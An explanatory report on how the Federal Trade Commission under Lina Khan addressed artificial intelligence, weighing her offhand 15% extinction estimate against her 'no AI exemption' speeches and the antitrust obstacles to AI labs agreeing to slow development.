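# What the Federal Trade Commission of 2021–2025 said about artificial intelligence and catastrophic risk

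## The agency, its laws and why its statements differ in weight

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a United States agency whose stated missions are to protect competition and consumers. Lina Khan, a legal scholar, chaired it from June 2021 to January 2025, when ChatGPT and its rivals turned generative AI into a mass-market business. Khan said repeatedly that AI is not exempt from existing laws, and her staff warned that a few firms could come to control the technology. On a podcast, Khan put the chance that AI kills everyone at "maybe like 15%".

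These positions are in tension, because many people who believe in a danger of that size want the leading AI companies to cooperate against it, for instance by agreeing to slow down, and competition law is meant to prevent agreements among competitors. In 2026 AI companies asked for what they called an antitrust waiver, government permission to hold certain talks or make certain agreements without liability, and people went back to Khan's record for guidance. Understanding that record requires some knowledge of how the FTC makes decisions, because much of what its chair says commits only her.

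### How the Commission decides

Congress created the FTC in 1914 and gave it five seats. The president nominates commissioners for seven-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party, according to the FTC's *Commissioners, Chairwomen and Chairmen of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025). Formal action requires a majority of the participating commissioners. The FTC's *Quorums* (2005), a notice amending its rules of practice, set the quorum at a majority of the members in office and not recused, so a Commission with three members can act on two votes.

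The president also picks the chair. The agency's rules, reproduced on the legislation site Lexaris, make the chair the "executive and administrative head" of the agency, who presides at meetings and takes part in all Commission decisions. In practice a chair directs the staff and chooses what they work on, but she has one vote and cannot issue a complaint against a company alone. In interviews she speaks only for herself. Khan's FTC biography carries a notice that her tweets represent her views alone.

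Most of the staff who bring cases work in the Bureau of Competition or the Bureau of Consumer Protection. Either bureau can handle AI cases, since a cloud company's stake in an AI developer raises competition issues and a chatbot sold with false claims raises consumer protection issues. Khan added an office of technology. After leaving the FTC, she told the podcast Capitalisn't that the office's data scientists, engineers and AI experts had worked alongside the lawyers and economists and made several lawsuits possible.

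Seven people besides Khan served as commissioners during her chairmanship, and the balance among them shifted a good deal:

| Period | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| June to October 2021 | Khan, Rohit Chopra, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter | Noah Joshua Phillips, Christine Wilson |
| October 2021 to May 2022 | Khan, Slaughter | Phillips, Wilson |
| May to October 2022 | Khan, Slaughter, Alvaro Bedoya | Phillips, Wilson |
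| October 2022 to March 2023 | Khan, Slaughter, Bedoya | Wilson |
| April 2023 to late March 2024 | Khan, Slaughter, Bedoya | none |
| Late March 2024 to January 2025 | Khan, Slaughter, Bedoya | Melissa Holyoak, Andrew Ferguson (from 2 April) |

For seven months, Khan needed at least one Republican vote to win a contested decision when all four members took part. For almost a year from April 2023, when public argument about generative AI was most intense, a unanimous vote meant that three Democrats agreed. A unanimous vote from the summer of 2024 is better evidence of a view that would outlast her time as chair.

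Khan took office on 15 June 2021, the day the Senate confirmed her (FTC, 2021). Her chairmanship ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump, on his first day back in office, named Ferguson, one of her two Republican colleagues, to replace her. According to her FTC biography, which gives the same date, she remained a commissioner until 31 January. The FTC list of chairs wrongly gives 31 January as the end of her chairmanship.

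While Khan served, the law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya in March 2025 without claiming any of these grounds. On 29 June 2026, a U.S. Supreme Court majority held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that this protection violated the Constitution, so the president can now remove commissioners at will. The Commission had only two members, both Republicans, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *U.S. Supreme Court Allows President To Remove FTC Commissioners*. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) reports that within days of the ruling, the agency issued an AI policy statement that closely follows the Trump administration's AI agenda. Readers therefore cannot assume that the FTC still holds the views on AI that it held under Khan.

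### Section 5, Section 1 and the Justice Department

The FTC's central law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which contains two bans. One covers unfair or deceptive acts or practices. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), a deceptive practice is a material claim or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and an unfair practice is, roughly, one that does consumers substantial harm that they cannot avoid and that no benefit outweighs. A company can break this ban on its own.

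Section 5's other ban covers unfair methods of competition, which include any conduct that would violate the Sherman Act or the Clayton Act. The Clayton Act matters mostly for mergers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade, which makes it the legal obstacle to AI companies jointly deciding to slow down.

Section 1 applies only where there is an agreement between separate parties. If a company decides on its own to delay its next model because it finds the model dangerous, it has made no agreement, and Section 1 does not apply. If two companies promise each other to delay, they have an agreement, and a court must decide whether it unlawfully restrains trade. The promise need not be in writing. Courts can infer an agreement from what companies told each other and how they then behaved, which is why lawyers worry about competitors even discussing their release plans.

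Courts judge agreements under Section 1 in two main ways. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers are illegal *per se*, meaning in themselves. Once the plaintiff has proved such an agreement, the defendants may not argue that the price was reasonable or their motives good. Such agreements have harmed buyers so regularly that courts see no point in holding a long trial about the effects of each one.

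Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, typically with evidence that the parties have enough market power to do so. The defendants can then point to benefits, such as a better product that none of them could have built alone. The plaintiff may reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefits, and the court weighs the remaining harm and benefits. Courts usually apply this test to joint research and common technical standards, and to many exchanges of information.

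Antitrust law has traditionally treated an agreement among competitors to limit output like price fixing, because scarcity raises prices. A promise to release fewer or later AI models can look like such an agreement, while sharing data about cyberattacks does not. Under the rule of reason, courts weigh only benefits to competition, such as lower prices, more output or better products, so a good social purpose is not a defence by itself. Anyone defending an agreement to slow AI development therefore has to explain how it helps competition or persuade Congress to exempt it from the antitrust laws.

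The Justice Department also enforces the Sherman Act and, unlike the FTC, can bring criminal prosecutions. Companies planning a large merger must notify both agencies. Outsiders often confuse the two. Khan took the blame for the failure of Spirit Airlines after the government contested its merger with JetBlue, although the hosts of Capitalisn't point out that the Justice Department brought that case. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue over agreements in restraint of trade. Favorable statements from an FTC chair would therefore give an AI company limited assurance, since she could not promise what the Justice Department, the states or private plaintiffs would do.

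### Khan, and the trouble with cooperating rivals

Khan began as a business reporter and researcher who looked at consolidation in markets from airlines to chicken farming. She made her name in 2017 with "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", a paper she published as a student at Yale Law School. She later worked as counsel to the antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee and taught at Columbia Law School. For decades enforcers and courts had relied on the consumer welfare standard, which in its narrow form asks whether conduct raises the prices consumers pay. Amazon passed this test because it kept prices low. Khan argued in the paper that a company could charge little and still gain power over a market, for example by owning infrastructure its competitors depend on, and that competition policy should therefore consider market structure as well as price. Crawford (2023), in *FTC Chair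 Lina Khan Delivers a Warning to Big Tech About A.I*, traces her approach as chair back to this paper. Supporters of this view are often called neo-Brandeisians, after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who distrusted bigness in business. Opponents accused her of protecting competitors at consumers' expense, and one rival mocked the school as "hipster antitrust".

That background bears fairly directly on AI. Many AI products are cheap or free, so prices alone might give an enforcer little reason to worry. One who looks at market structure will ask who owns the chips, the data centres and the largest models, and will probably be wary of arrangements that bring those owners closer together.

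This report also uses terms from the debate about AI safety. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *P(doom)* is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. These estimates are hard to compare because people define doom differently and consider different periods. Some also assume that far more capable AI gets built, while others include the chance that it never does. A *frontier lab* is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Safety coordination* is any joint action by competing AI companies to reduce risk. It ranges from mild measures, such as sharing data about threats, to a *pacing agreement*, in which frontier labs agree to limit how fast they develop or release more capable models.

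With about eight billion people alive, a literal 15% chance of everyone dying means an expected 1.2 billion deaths, more than any war or epidemic has caused. If haste also makes the danger worse, a frontier lab that rushes to be first gains money and standing for itself, while the risk it adds falls on the whole world. A lab that slows down alone gives up its place and, if the others carry on, reduces the total danger only a little. So all the labs might prefer that everyone slow down, yet none does. An agreement is the obvious way out, and someone who believes the 15% figure seems to have a strong reason to want one.

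An antitrust enforcer looking at the same situation sees competitors who have found a reason to compete less. She knows from her training that cartels usually offer a respectable reason, often that they are protecting quality or preventing "ruinous" competition. A pacing agreement would save its members a great deal of money and help the current leaders stay ahead. If it included standards that only large companies could meet, it would also keep newcomers out. Sincere and cynical labs might sign the same text, and the enforcer cannot tell them apart by asking what they intend. Because the benefit would be avoiding a catastrophe, she will also have trouble confirming afterwards that the public got anything in return.

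The race between the labs is therefore a danger on one view and a protection on the other. Khan appears to have held much of both views. It is unclear whether an enforcer can do that consistently or must give up one of them when companies ask for permission.

### What each kind of statement can prove

The evidence on Khan and her agency ranges from an offhand number to formal legal action, and it does not all deserve the same weight. A podcast answer is the weakest evidence of agency policy because it is unprepared, comes from one of up to five commissioners, and has no legal effect. It may be rather good evidence of what Khan personally believes, since no speechwriter edited it.

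A speech or signed article by the chair carries more weight, because she chooses the words knowing that companies and their lawyers will study them, and she directs the staff who would act on them. But it does not bind the other commissioners.

The staff post ranks next. It is published on the FTC's website and signed by staff, but the commissioners have not voted on it and it is not binding. This ranking is debatable, because a chair's speech may be a better guide to the next lawsuit. The argument for ranking the post above the speech is that the post reflects the work of the people who investigate companies and build the cases.

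A staff report carries still more weight, mainly because of the evidence it can draw on. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission order companies to answer written questions about their business, even when it accuses nobody of wrongdoing, and it can fine those that refuse. A report on a 6(b) study therefore rests on evidence that outsiders do not have. Its conclusions are still the staff's, and commissioners who agree to publish it need not share them.

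The Commission itself acts by voting. It can vote to order a 6(b) study, issue a complaint, accept a settlement or adopt a rule, and these votes mean different things. An order for a study shows that the commissioners wanted information. A complaint requires only "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law, and a company can settle without admitting that it did. According to the FTC overview, any single commissioner may sign a subpoena once the Commission has passed a resolution covering the matter, so news that the agency has demanded documents from an AI company does not mean that a majority has judged the company's conduct.

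A court judgment is the strongest evidence because it shows whether the agency's reading of the law holds up against an opponent. Khan's sometimes did not. Crawford reports that at Stanford in November 2023 she acknowledged that the FTC had failed to stop Microsoft from buying the game developer Activision and Meta from buying a maker of virtual reality apps. But she added that the Meta opinion had "created a roadmap for enforcers" because of how the judge applied competition rules to digital markets. A lost case can show a good deal about what an agency wanted, but it mainly shows that the agency's position did not prevail.

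This ranking reflects authority, not relevance. A unanimous vote about cloud contracts outranks a podcast answer about extinction as a statement of FTC policy, but it contains no information about extinction. The agency's silence on a subject is also hard to interpret. FTC investigations are ordinarily confidential, so the agency may have looked into matters during Khan's chairmanship that it never made public.

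## Khan's interview answers on extinction risk

### The Hard Fork interview

Khan gave her 15% figure in an interview with the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton on Hard Fork, The New York Times' technology podcast. The episode, *Personalized GPTs Are Here + F.T.C. Chair Lina Khan on A.I. Competition*, came out on 10 November 2023. The Times described the interview as a conversation about the FTC's approach to AI and whether Khan's tactics against big technology companies were working, and did not mention extinction.

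Extinction risk came up twice. The hosts first asked about the gravest dangers people attribute to AI, such as its use to make biological weapons and a takeover by AI systems. Khan said she was "very grateful that it's not my job to think about that level of risk". She then turned to voice-cloning scams, discrimination and privacy. In a typical voice-cloning scam, a criminal phones a grandparent, uses software to imitate a grandchild's voice, and asks for money to get out of trouble.

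Khan said that thinking about the larger dangers was not part of her job, but she did not call them imaginary. That is a reasonable view for the head of a consumer protection and competition agency. The FTC learns about scams from victims' complaints, and an AI takeover that has not happened has no victims to complain.

The hosts ended by asking Khan for her p(doom), which they explained as the chance that AI would "kill us all". She said she would "stay an optimist" and hedge towards a low number. When asked whether the number was zero, she said, "No, not zero. Maybe like 15%."

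Khan gave a figure only when the alternative was to leave zero as her answer. It is unclear how her hedging affected the number. She may have had a higher one in mind and lowered it, or she may have thought 15% was low compared with the numbers she had heard from people in the industry. Newton has put his estimate at 5% and Roose at 5% to 15%, which would place Khan, a self-described optimist, at the top of her hosts' range.

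The exchange is decent evidence that Khan did not regard the danger as negligible, since she was a sitting chair speaking on the record and could easily have laughed the question off. It is poor evidence for the number, because someone who says "maybe like 15%" might say 5% or 25% a week later without having changed her mind. The answer also does not show what she thought anyone should do about the danger, although elsewhere in the interview she talked about the risks of centralised systems and about holding upstream companies responsible.

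### What the 15% leaves out

Khan gave no time horizon, though a 15% chance of extinction by 2030 would threaten people alive today far more than the same chance spread over the next thousand years. She did not define the outcome beyond the hosts' "kill us all", so it is unclear whether she would count a plague that people designed with AI's help. She also did not say whether she had factored in what governments might do to prevent a disaster.

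Khan did not explain how she reached her answer, so critics have no stated assumptions to dispute. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had explained his reasoning a few months earlier, when he put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at around 20%. He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade. He then judged it more likely than not that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those two inputs gives at least 25%, so Bengio must have adjusted the result somewhere, but critics can still see his assumptions and dispute them.

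These omissions matter when people list her figure alongside others'. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several estimates in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off a public panic about them. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) gives two from the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The table lists these, a few others and Khan's, with the outcome each person was talking about.

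| Person or group | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lina Khan, FTC chair (2023) | AI kills everyone | None given | "Maybe like 15%" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Human extinction | None given | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | Human extinction | Within the next decade | Over 10% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (2024) | AI kills everyone | None given | About 20% |
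| Daniel Kokotajlo (2024) | "Some sort of catastrophe" | None given | About 70% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher (2023) | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within 10 years of building powerful AI | About 50% |
| AI researchers in a survey (2023) | Extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |

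Kokotajlo's two answers show how much wording can change an estimate. He gave them one after the other in the same interview, and the second is more than three times the first. The answers are consistent because every extinction is a catastrophe, but many catastrophes would leave survivors. Amodei's 25% may therefore express either less or more fear of extinction than Khan's 15%, because "really, really badly" is too vague to tell which.

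The time period has a similar effect. Anyone who puts extinction within a decade at over 10%, as Hubinger does, must put extinction within a century at least as high. The conditions an estimate assumes can matter even more. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that people will build AI far more capable than themselves, and a 50% chance of doom if they do. That person can report a p(doom) of 50% by assuming that such AI gets built, or 30% by allowing that it might not be (ignoring any danger from weaker systems). Christiano's estimate assumes that powerful AI exists, but it is unclear whether Khan's does.

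Estimates of the danger also depend on how far people defer to others. Hinton has said that his own impression of the danger is above 50%, but that he lowers it to 10–20% after taking everything into account, including other people's views. Khan is a lawyer with no technical background in AI, so her number probably owed a great deal to what she had heard from people who build or study it. If so, it is not additional evidence about the danger itself.

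Surveys reduce some of these problems by asking many people the same question. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked about a broader outcome than Khan considered, extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and only within a hundred years. Her 15% is almost the same as the mean answer and three times the median. The mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers, while half answered 5% or less. Khan can therefore look like a typical expert or a rather worried one, depending on whether a writer cites the mean or the median.

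Seven months before the podcast, Khan's fellow commissioner Bedoya (2023) quoted an older survey in *Early Thoughts on Generative AI*. He told an audience of privacy professionals that the median expert gave a 5% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". He said the survey was from the previous year, but his footnote cites a 2018 article by Katja Grace and colleagues. Extinction is only an example in that wording, so a respondent could reasonably have counted permanent tyranny without any deaths as extremely bad.

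The comparison shows little more than that 15% was an unremarkable answer among people who took the danger seriously. According to Axios, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside the labs hear the same number as passengers would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety warn of a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Khan's job was much closer to aircraft safety than to research, but her "maybe like" and talk of optimism suggest that she was using the number loosely, as the researchers do.

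### Taking the number literally

If Khan had meant 15% as a considered estimate, it would have implied the 1.2 billion expected deaths worldwide mentioned earlier. The FTC is responsible for American consumers, so it is fairer to count only them. Fifteen percent of about 340 million people is 51 million expected deaths.

By comparison, the agency put real effort into the harm from subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Under Khan, it received thousands of complaints about them, including from gym members who had moved to another state and whose gyms still insisted that they cancel in person. The FTC tried to require businesses to make cancelling as easy as signing up. Discussing such rules in *Lina Khan on AI and More* (Krugman, 2026), Khan cited estimates that New Yorkers alone could be losing over $160 million a year. New York City has about one-fortieth of the country's population, so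 if other Americans lose money at the same rate, the national loss is about $6.4 billion a year.

US agencies commonly value a life at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million each, 51 million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $510 trillion, or about 80,000 years of subscription losses.

That comparison overstates the case for working on extinction, because the FTC could not have eliminated the risk. But if its best efforts had reduced the risk by a thousandth, from 15% to 14.985%, they would still have saved an expected 51,000 American lives, worth $510 billion by the same measure, or about 80 years of subscription losses. On these assumptions, a chair who believed the 15% estimate and saw even a slight chance of lowering it would have had to reorganize the agency's work around doing so.

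Khan gave a p(doom) of 15% when she could have said zero. Her first answer on the podcast, that this level of risk was not her job, is compatible with a high p(doom). It could be read as saying that an agency that enforces laws against deception and unfair competition may have no means of preventing an AI takeover, but is still needed to stop scams. But a senior official who firmly believed there was a 15% chance of everyone dying, and that preventing it was another body's job, would presumably have pressed that body to act. There is no public evidence that Khan did so, or that she or the agency ever used the number to set a priority.

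### Khan's later appearances

Eleven weeks after the podcast, Khan opened the agency's Tech Summit on AI with a prepared speech. According to the transcript from the FTC (2024), she acknowledged that the technology had inspired "awe, wonder, apprehension, and fear". The dangers she described were fraud, discrimination, surveillance and control of the technology by a handful of companies. Her one example of a physical disaster was Boeing, whose safety failures she blamed partly on the loss of competition after the government let it buy its main American rival in the 1990s. She did not mention extinction or AI takeover. That omission is more significant than most, because her audience was there to discuss AI and she could have chosen any of its dangers.

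On 8 January 2025, twelve days before her chairmanship ended, Khan spoke at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. According to Combs, in *Departing FTC chairwoman Lina Khan warns against 'AI hype'*, she complained that sellers were exaggerating what AI tools could do and said that the FTC had brought cases over false promises of business opportunities. This concern about products that do too little is compatible with worry about extinction, since today's tools may be oversold and later ones may still prove dangerous. Combs reports no remark about extinction, but the article is short and so is only weak evidence that Khan made none.

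The conversation with Krugman, an economist, was in July 2026, almost eighteen months after Khan left office. Krugman asked her where the FTC had been heading on AI. She talked about bottlenecks in the supply of chips and computing power, companies' use of personal data to train models, and voice cloning. Near the end, he asked which competition issue people were neglecting. She answered that AI could deepen consolidation in other industries and make it easier for companies to fix prices.

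Krugman never asked about extinction, and Khan did not bring it up. The interview came two months before the panic that Axios describes, so she had less reason to revisit an old answer than in September, when she spoke publicly about the AI companies' request for an antitrust waiver. She did not repeat, revise or withdraw the 15% figure in any of these three appearances, so they do not show whether she still stood by it.

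### The other commissioners

Of Khan's colleagues, Bedoya addressed the subject most directly. In an April 2023 speech, in which he spoke only for himself, he said that he did not see "the existential threats to our society that others do". But he did not consider the developers' fears irrelevant, and pointed out that developers often could not predict what their models would do or explain how they did it. For example, OpenAI's engineers had removed non-English websites from the training data of GPT-2, an early language model, and then found that it could translate some French. It had learned from a small amount of French text they had missed, about one five-hundredth of what similar earlier translation systems had used.

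Bedoya asked his audience to imagine Apple launching the iPhone to 100 million users without knowing what it could do or why, while claiming to be frightened of it. He said consumer protection agencies had never dealt with anything like that. His point applies whatever the chance of extinction, because a company that sells a product it says it fears already has a problem with its customers.

Bedoya objected to the talk of existential threats for two reasons. It could distract people from the automated systems that already help decide who gets parole, a job, a home, a loan or a hospital bed, and companies were using it as a reason for secrecy. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had withheld the model's size, its training data and much else, citing both competition and safety. Bedoya called this a mistake because outside researchers and the government could not test a model they knew so little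 about.

Neither objection shows that the danger is small. Bedoya quoted the 5% survey result but did not say why he thought the experts were wrong, and he offered no evidence that concern about extinction had taken attention away from hiring or housing. His point about secrecy had better support, since he could cite a document in which a company gave a safety reason for secrecy that also protected it from competitors.

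Khan and Bedoya seem to have disagreed about the probability of extinction but hardly differed on what the FTC should work on. Both talked about extinction briefly and then moved on to fraud, discrimination or decisions about people's lives. Bedoya saw no existential threat but wanted much the same from the FTC, which makes it harder to argue that Khan's 15% estimate influenced the agency. Slaughter, the third Democrat, is not known to have made a comparable statement.

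The available remarks by the two Republicans, Holyoak and Ferguson, date from after Khan's chairmanship, so although both served under her, the remarks are evidence about the FTC under her successors. In Law360's *FTC's Holyoak Wants 'Predictable' Regulatory Space For AI* (2025), Holyoak promises to keep policing fraud and deception that use AI but warns against "excessive regulation". Her privacy priorities were AI, protecting children and teenagers online, and the sale of location data. According to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*, Ferguson, by then the chair, told lawmakers that "we address problems as they arise".

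Ferguson based this partly on the observation that AI was changing faster than even its engineers could predict. Bedoya had started from much the same observation but concluded that companies should be more careful before releasing their products, whereas Ferguson concluded that regulators should be more careful before intervening. Ferguson's approach is at least workable for most consumer harms, since the agency can sue after the first victims complain and perhaps get their money back. It offers no protection against extinction, because the agency could not act afterward, but there is no sign that Ferguson had extinction in mind.

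## The speeches and articles that said there is no AI exemption

Khan spoke about extinction only when interviewers asked, but she raised the legal status of AI herself. Between April 2023 and April 2024, she told audiences on at least seven occasions, in these or similar words, that there is "no AI exemption" from the law.

Listeners can take three claims from the phrase "no AI exemption." The first is that existing laws apply to companies that make or use AI. The second, which Khan sometimes added, is that a company cannot excuse a violation by pointing to the innovation it promises. Some people might extend this to any social benefit, including safety. The third is that existing laws are enough, so Congress need not pass new ones. It matters which of these claims Khan made, because someone who accepts that Section 1 applies to a pacing agreement may still want Congress to exempt such agreements.

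| Date | Occasion | Wording | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2023 | Joint statement with three other agencies | "no AI exemption to the laws on the books" | Prepared |
| 3 May 2023 | Article in The New York Times | "not exempt from existing rules" | Prepared |
| 4 October 2023 | Roundtable on creative work | "no AI exemption to the laws on the books" | Added while speaking |
| 2 November 2023 | Speech at Stanford | "no AI exemption from the laws on the books" | Prepared |
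| 25 January 2024 | Tech Summit | The same words, twice | Prepared |
| 13 March 2024 | Carnegie Endowment | The same words | Answer to a question |
| April 2024 | Antitrust conference in Washington | "no exemption", followed by a list of laws | Spoken |

### The joint statement and the Times article

The phrase goes back at least to 25 April 2023, when Khan and officials from three other bodies promised to enforce their laws against harmful automated systems. According to the FTC, the other officials came from the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. These bodies deal largely with discrimination and consumer finance, so biased decisions about jobs, housing and loans were a natural theme. O'Brien (2023) reports in *FTC Chair Lina Khan says she will ‘not hesitate to crack down’* that Khan also raised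 competition, warning that established companies "may be tempted to crush, absorb or otherwise unlawfully restrain new entrants".

In her own *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding the Joint Interagency Statement* (2023), Khan wrote that AI tools were "not emerging in a legal vacuum" and that each of the four agencies had the authority to "readily combat AI-driven harm". The sentence containing the second remark goes on to mention "unlawful business practices", so she may have meant only that the agencies could act when companies used AI to break existing laws, rather than that those laws were enough.

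Eight days later Khan explained her reasons more fully in a New York Times article, *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How* (2023). She compared the arrival of generative AI with the mid-2000s, when Facebook and Google grew quickly by offering services that looked free. The companies made their money by tracking users, she wrote, and some used aggressive tactics to buy or lock out competitors. The FTC later found reason to believe that several had broken the law, and a handful became dominant. Khan thought different policy choices could have prevented this, and she wanted officials to make better ones for AI while the market was young.

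She expected trouble from companies that control cloud services, computing power and data, because they could favour or cut off the start-ups that depend on them. She also said that price-setting software, which businesses already used for goods such as laundry detergent, could help competitors collude. She promised to look at both scammers and the "upstream firms" whose tools they use.

The comparison with the 2000s is an argument for acting before harm becomes hard to undo. People who fear an AI catastrophe argue in much the same way, but Khan applied the argument to privacy and market power, where mistakes are at least partly reversible, since a court can break up a company years after it became dominant.

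Despite its headline, the article proposes no new statute or agency. Later that month, an interviewer at a Manhattan bookstore asked Khan to explain the article's goals. According to CIO Dive, she said that companies had to make sure they were operating within the law and that the FTC was concerned about market leaders squeezing their competitors.

### The roundtable and the Stanford speech

In October 2023 the FTC held an online discussion with writers, actors, musicians and other artists about generative AI. Khan's prepared text, *Remarks of Chair Khan* (2023), does not contain the phrase "no AI exemption". The FTC's transcript, *Creative Economy and Generative AI* (2023), shows that she added it while speaking and said that laws against unfair methods of competition, collusion, discrimination and deception "still entirely apply". This suggests that she regarded the phrase as her own standing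 message.

This time she used the railways as her historical comparison, saying they opened new markets to farmers and then left many of them dependent on a single company. She said Congress created the FTC to enforce fair competition, and that the agency had to keep applying the same principles as technology changed.

Slaughter, who spoke next, agreed that both of Section 5's bans apply to AI as they had to every other new technology in the past hundred years. But she thought there might also be "gaps in the law that need to be filled". *FTC Chair Lina Khan*, a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, concluded that all three commissioners then in office believed existing law let the FTC regulate certain uses of AI. The commissioners had not voted on that position, however.

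At Stanford a month later, Khan went from saying that innovation is no excuse to arguing that antitrust enforcement causes innovation. Her speech, *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2023), responded to the investor Bill Gurley, who had credited Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington. She cited a 1956 settlement that made the telephone company AT&T license its existing patents for free. She also cited the Justice Department's suit against IBM, which began selling software separately from its computers, and the 1998 suit against Microsoft, which she said had made room for small companies like Google.

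The cases support her unevenly. For the AT&T patents, she cited research by Martin Watzinger and colleagues. They found a lasting increase in innovation in other industries but no effect in telecommunications equipment, where AT&T could still exclude competitors. The IBM suit lasted 13 years, as Bove (2023) notes in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*, and the government dropped it, so IBM changed its business under pressure but without losing in court. The Microsoft example depends on a guess about what Microsoft would otherwise have done to Google.

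In her Stanford speech, Khan said that there is no exemption from any of the laws on the books. Crawford quotes her as referring to the "[antitrust] laws", which can mislead readers because the bracketed word is an insertion.

### Boeing and the "national champions"

At the January 2024 Tech Summit, Khan tied the phrase to particular kinds of conduct. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), she said that AI companies may be breaking the law if they deceive users about how they collect data, deceptively change their terms of service, or claim they cannot make their products work with others' without sacrificing privacy and security. With the last example, she came closer than in any of her other texts from that year to saying that a protective motive is no excuse. But the example concerns a company giving a doubtful reason for its own conduct, which is different from competitors agreeing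 on a safety measure.

Khan also wanted liability to match "capability and control". The FTC would look for whoever drove or enabled a violation, even a supplier several steps away from the victim. She modeled this on the agency's work against illegal robocalls, in which it had pursued internet phone providers as well as telemarketers.

Khan warned about Boeing less than three weeks after a panel blew out of one of the company's planes in flight. She said that "when you concentrate production, you concentrate risk". She argued that policymakers had shielded companies like Boeing from competition and that market power had hidden their decline.

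She developed this into a full speech at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research organisation, in March. A "national champion" is a large domestic company that a government protects so that it can beat foreign competitors. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), she said that people were starting to argue for protecting America's leading technology companies in this way, and to warn that antitrust cases would hand victory to China. She said that Japan and Europe had protected their champions in the 1970s while the United States sued IBM and AT&T, and that the protected companies fell behind.

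Khan doubted that American technology companies would put national interests first. Several wanted more access to the Chinese market, and Apple had agreed in 2018 to keep Chinese customers' cloud data on servers in mainland China. She also gave a recent example of a market doing well without consolidation. The FTC had sued to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm, and the deal failed. Nvidia kept producing new chips, and Arm's share price doubled after it went public.

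The Lexington Institute's *Lina Khan’s “National Champions” Canard* called this a "fundamentally misleading campaign" against leading defence and technology companies. Khan's examples are selective. She attributed Boeing's decline to its 1997 purchase of McDonnell Douglas, relying largely on the word of the head of United Airlines, a major Boeing customer. Airbus, which she praised for spending more on research, exists because European governments wanted a champion of their own.

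The speech matters for AI safety because fear of losing to China is also a common objection to slowing down. Khan's scepticism about the race could in principle help the case for a pause, but her argument about resilience helps much less. Her main example was a Louisiana factory that made all of North America's black powder, an explosive used in artillery rounds, until a spark destroyed it in 2021. A second factory would have kept the supply going. But if a technology might kill everyone, adding a second producer also adds another place where the accident can happen. Having more competitors makes shortages less likely, but does not obviously make a dangerous product safer for the public.

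Khan used the phrase about exemptions at Carnegie when answering an audience question, not in her prepared text. She was asked when the law should treat an act committed with AI differently from the same act committed without it. According to Mintz's *FTC Chair Khan*, she replied that price fixing and fraud are illegal and that using AI does not give anyone a "free pass".

A month later, at an antitrust conference in Washington, Khan said that technology companies had tried to "dazzle" policymakers. According to PYMNTS's *Regulators Not ‘Dazzled’ by AI Companies’ Attempts to Avoid Scrutiny*, which relays a Bloomberg report, she said there was no AI exemption from the laws against collusion, price fixing, monopolisation and fraud. She no longer listed discrimination, perhaps because she was talking to antitrust lawyers. Collusion and price fixing are offences that companies commit together,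 so this version is the most relevant to the September 2026 dispute over the antitrust waiver, in which the phrase came up again.

### Whether Khan thought existing law was enough

Khan said throughout the year that existing law applies to AI. On three of the seven occasions (the joint statement, the Stanford speech and the Tech Summit), she added that claims of innovation must not be a cover for lawbreaking. There is much less evidence that she considered existing law sufficient, and most of it comes from spring 2023. In the Times, Khan called the FTC "well equipped with legal jurisdiction" to handle the issues AI raised, including collusion, monopolisation, mergers, price discrimination and unfair methods of competition. But jurisdiction is only the power to bring a case. An agency that has it can still lose because the law allows the conduct, or win and recover nothing for the victims.

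She complained of the latter problem at Stanford. In 2021 the Supreme Court had limited the FTC's power to get money back for consumers, and according to Crawford, Khan called on Congress to give the agency that power. She also worried that AI would make scams worse while there was no clear "liability regime" for punishing the people behind them. So by November 2023 she wanted new legislation on at least one point. The Hill's *FTC chair Khan says more clarity, firepower needed for AI fight ahead* quotes her more general remark that it is "always good for Congress to be clarifying the law where needed".

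Mintz reports that at Carnegie she wondered whether antitrust would be enough to restrain market power in AI, or whether the country needed "an additional set of policy tools" like those it had traditionally used for infrastructure. Such tools have included requiring railways and telephone companies to serve all customers on fair terms. This goes well beyond antitrust law, which usually leaves companies free to choose their customers.

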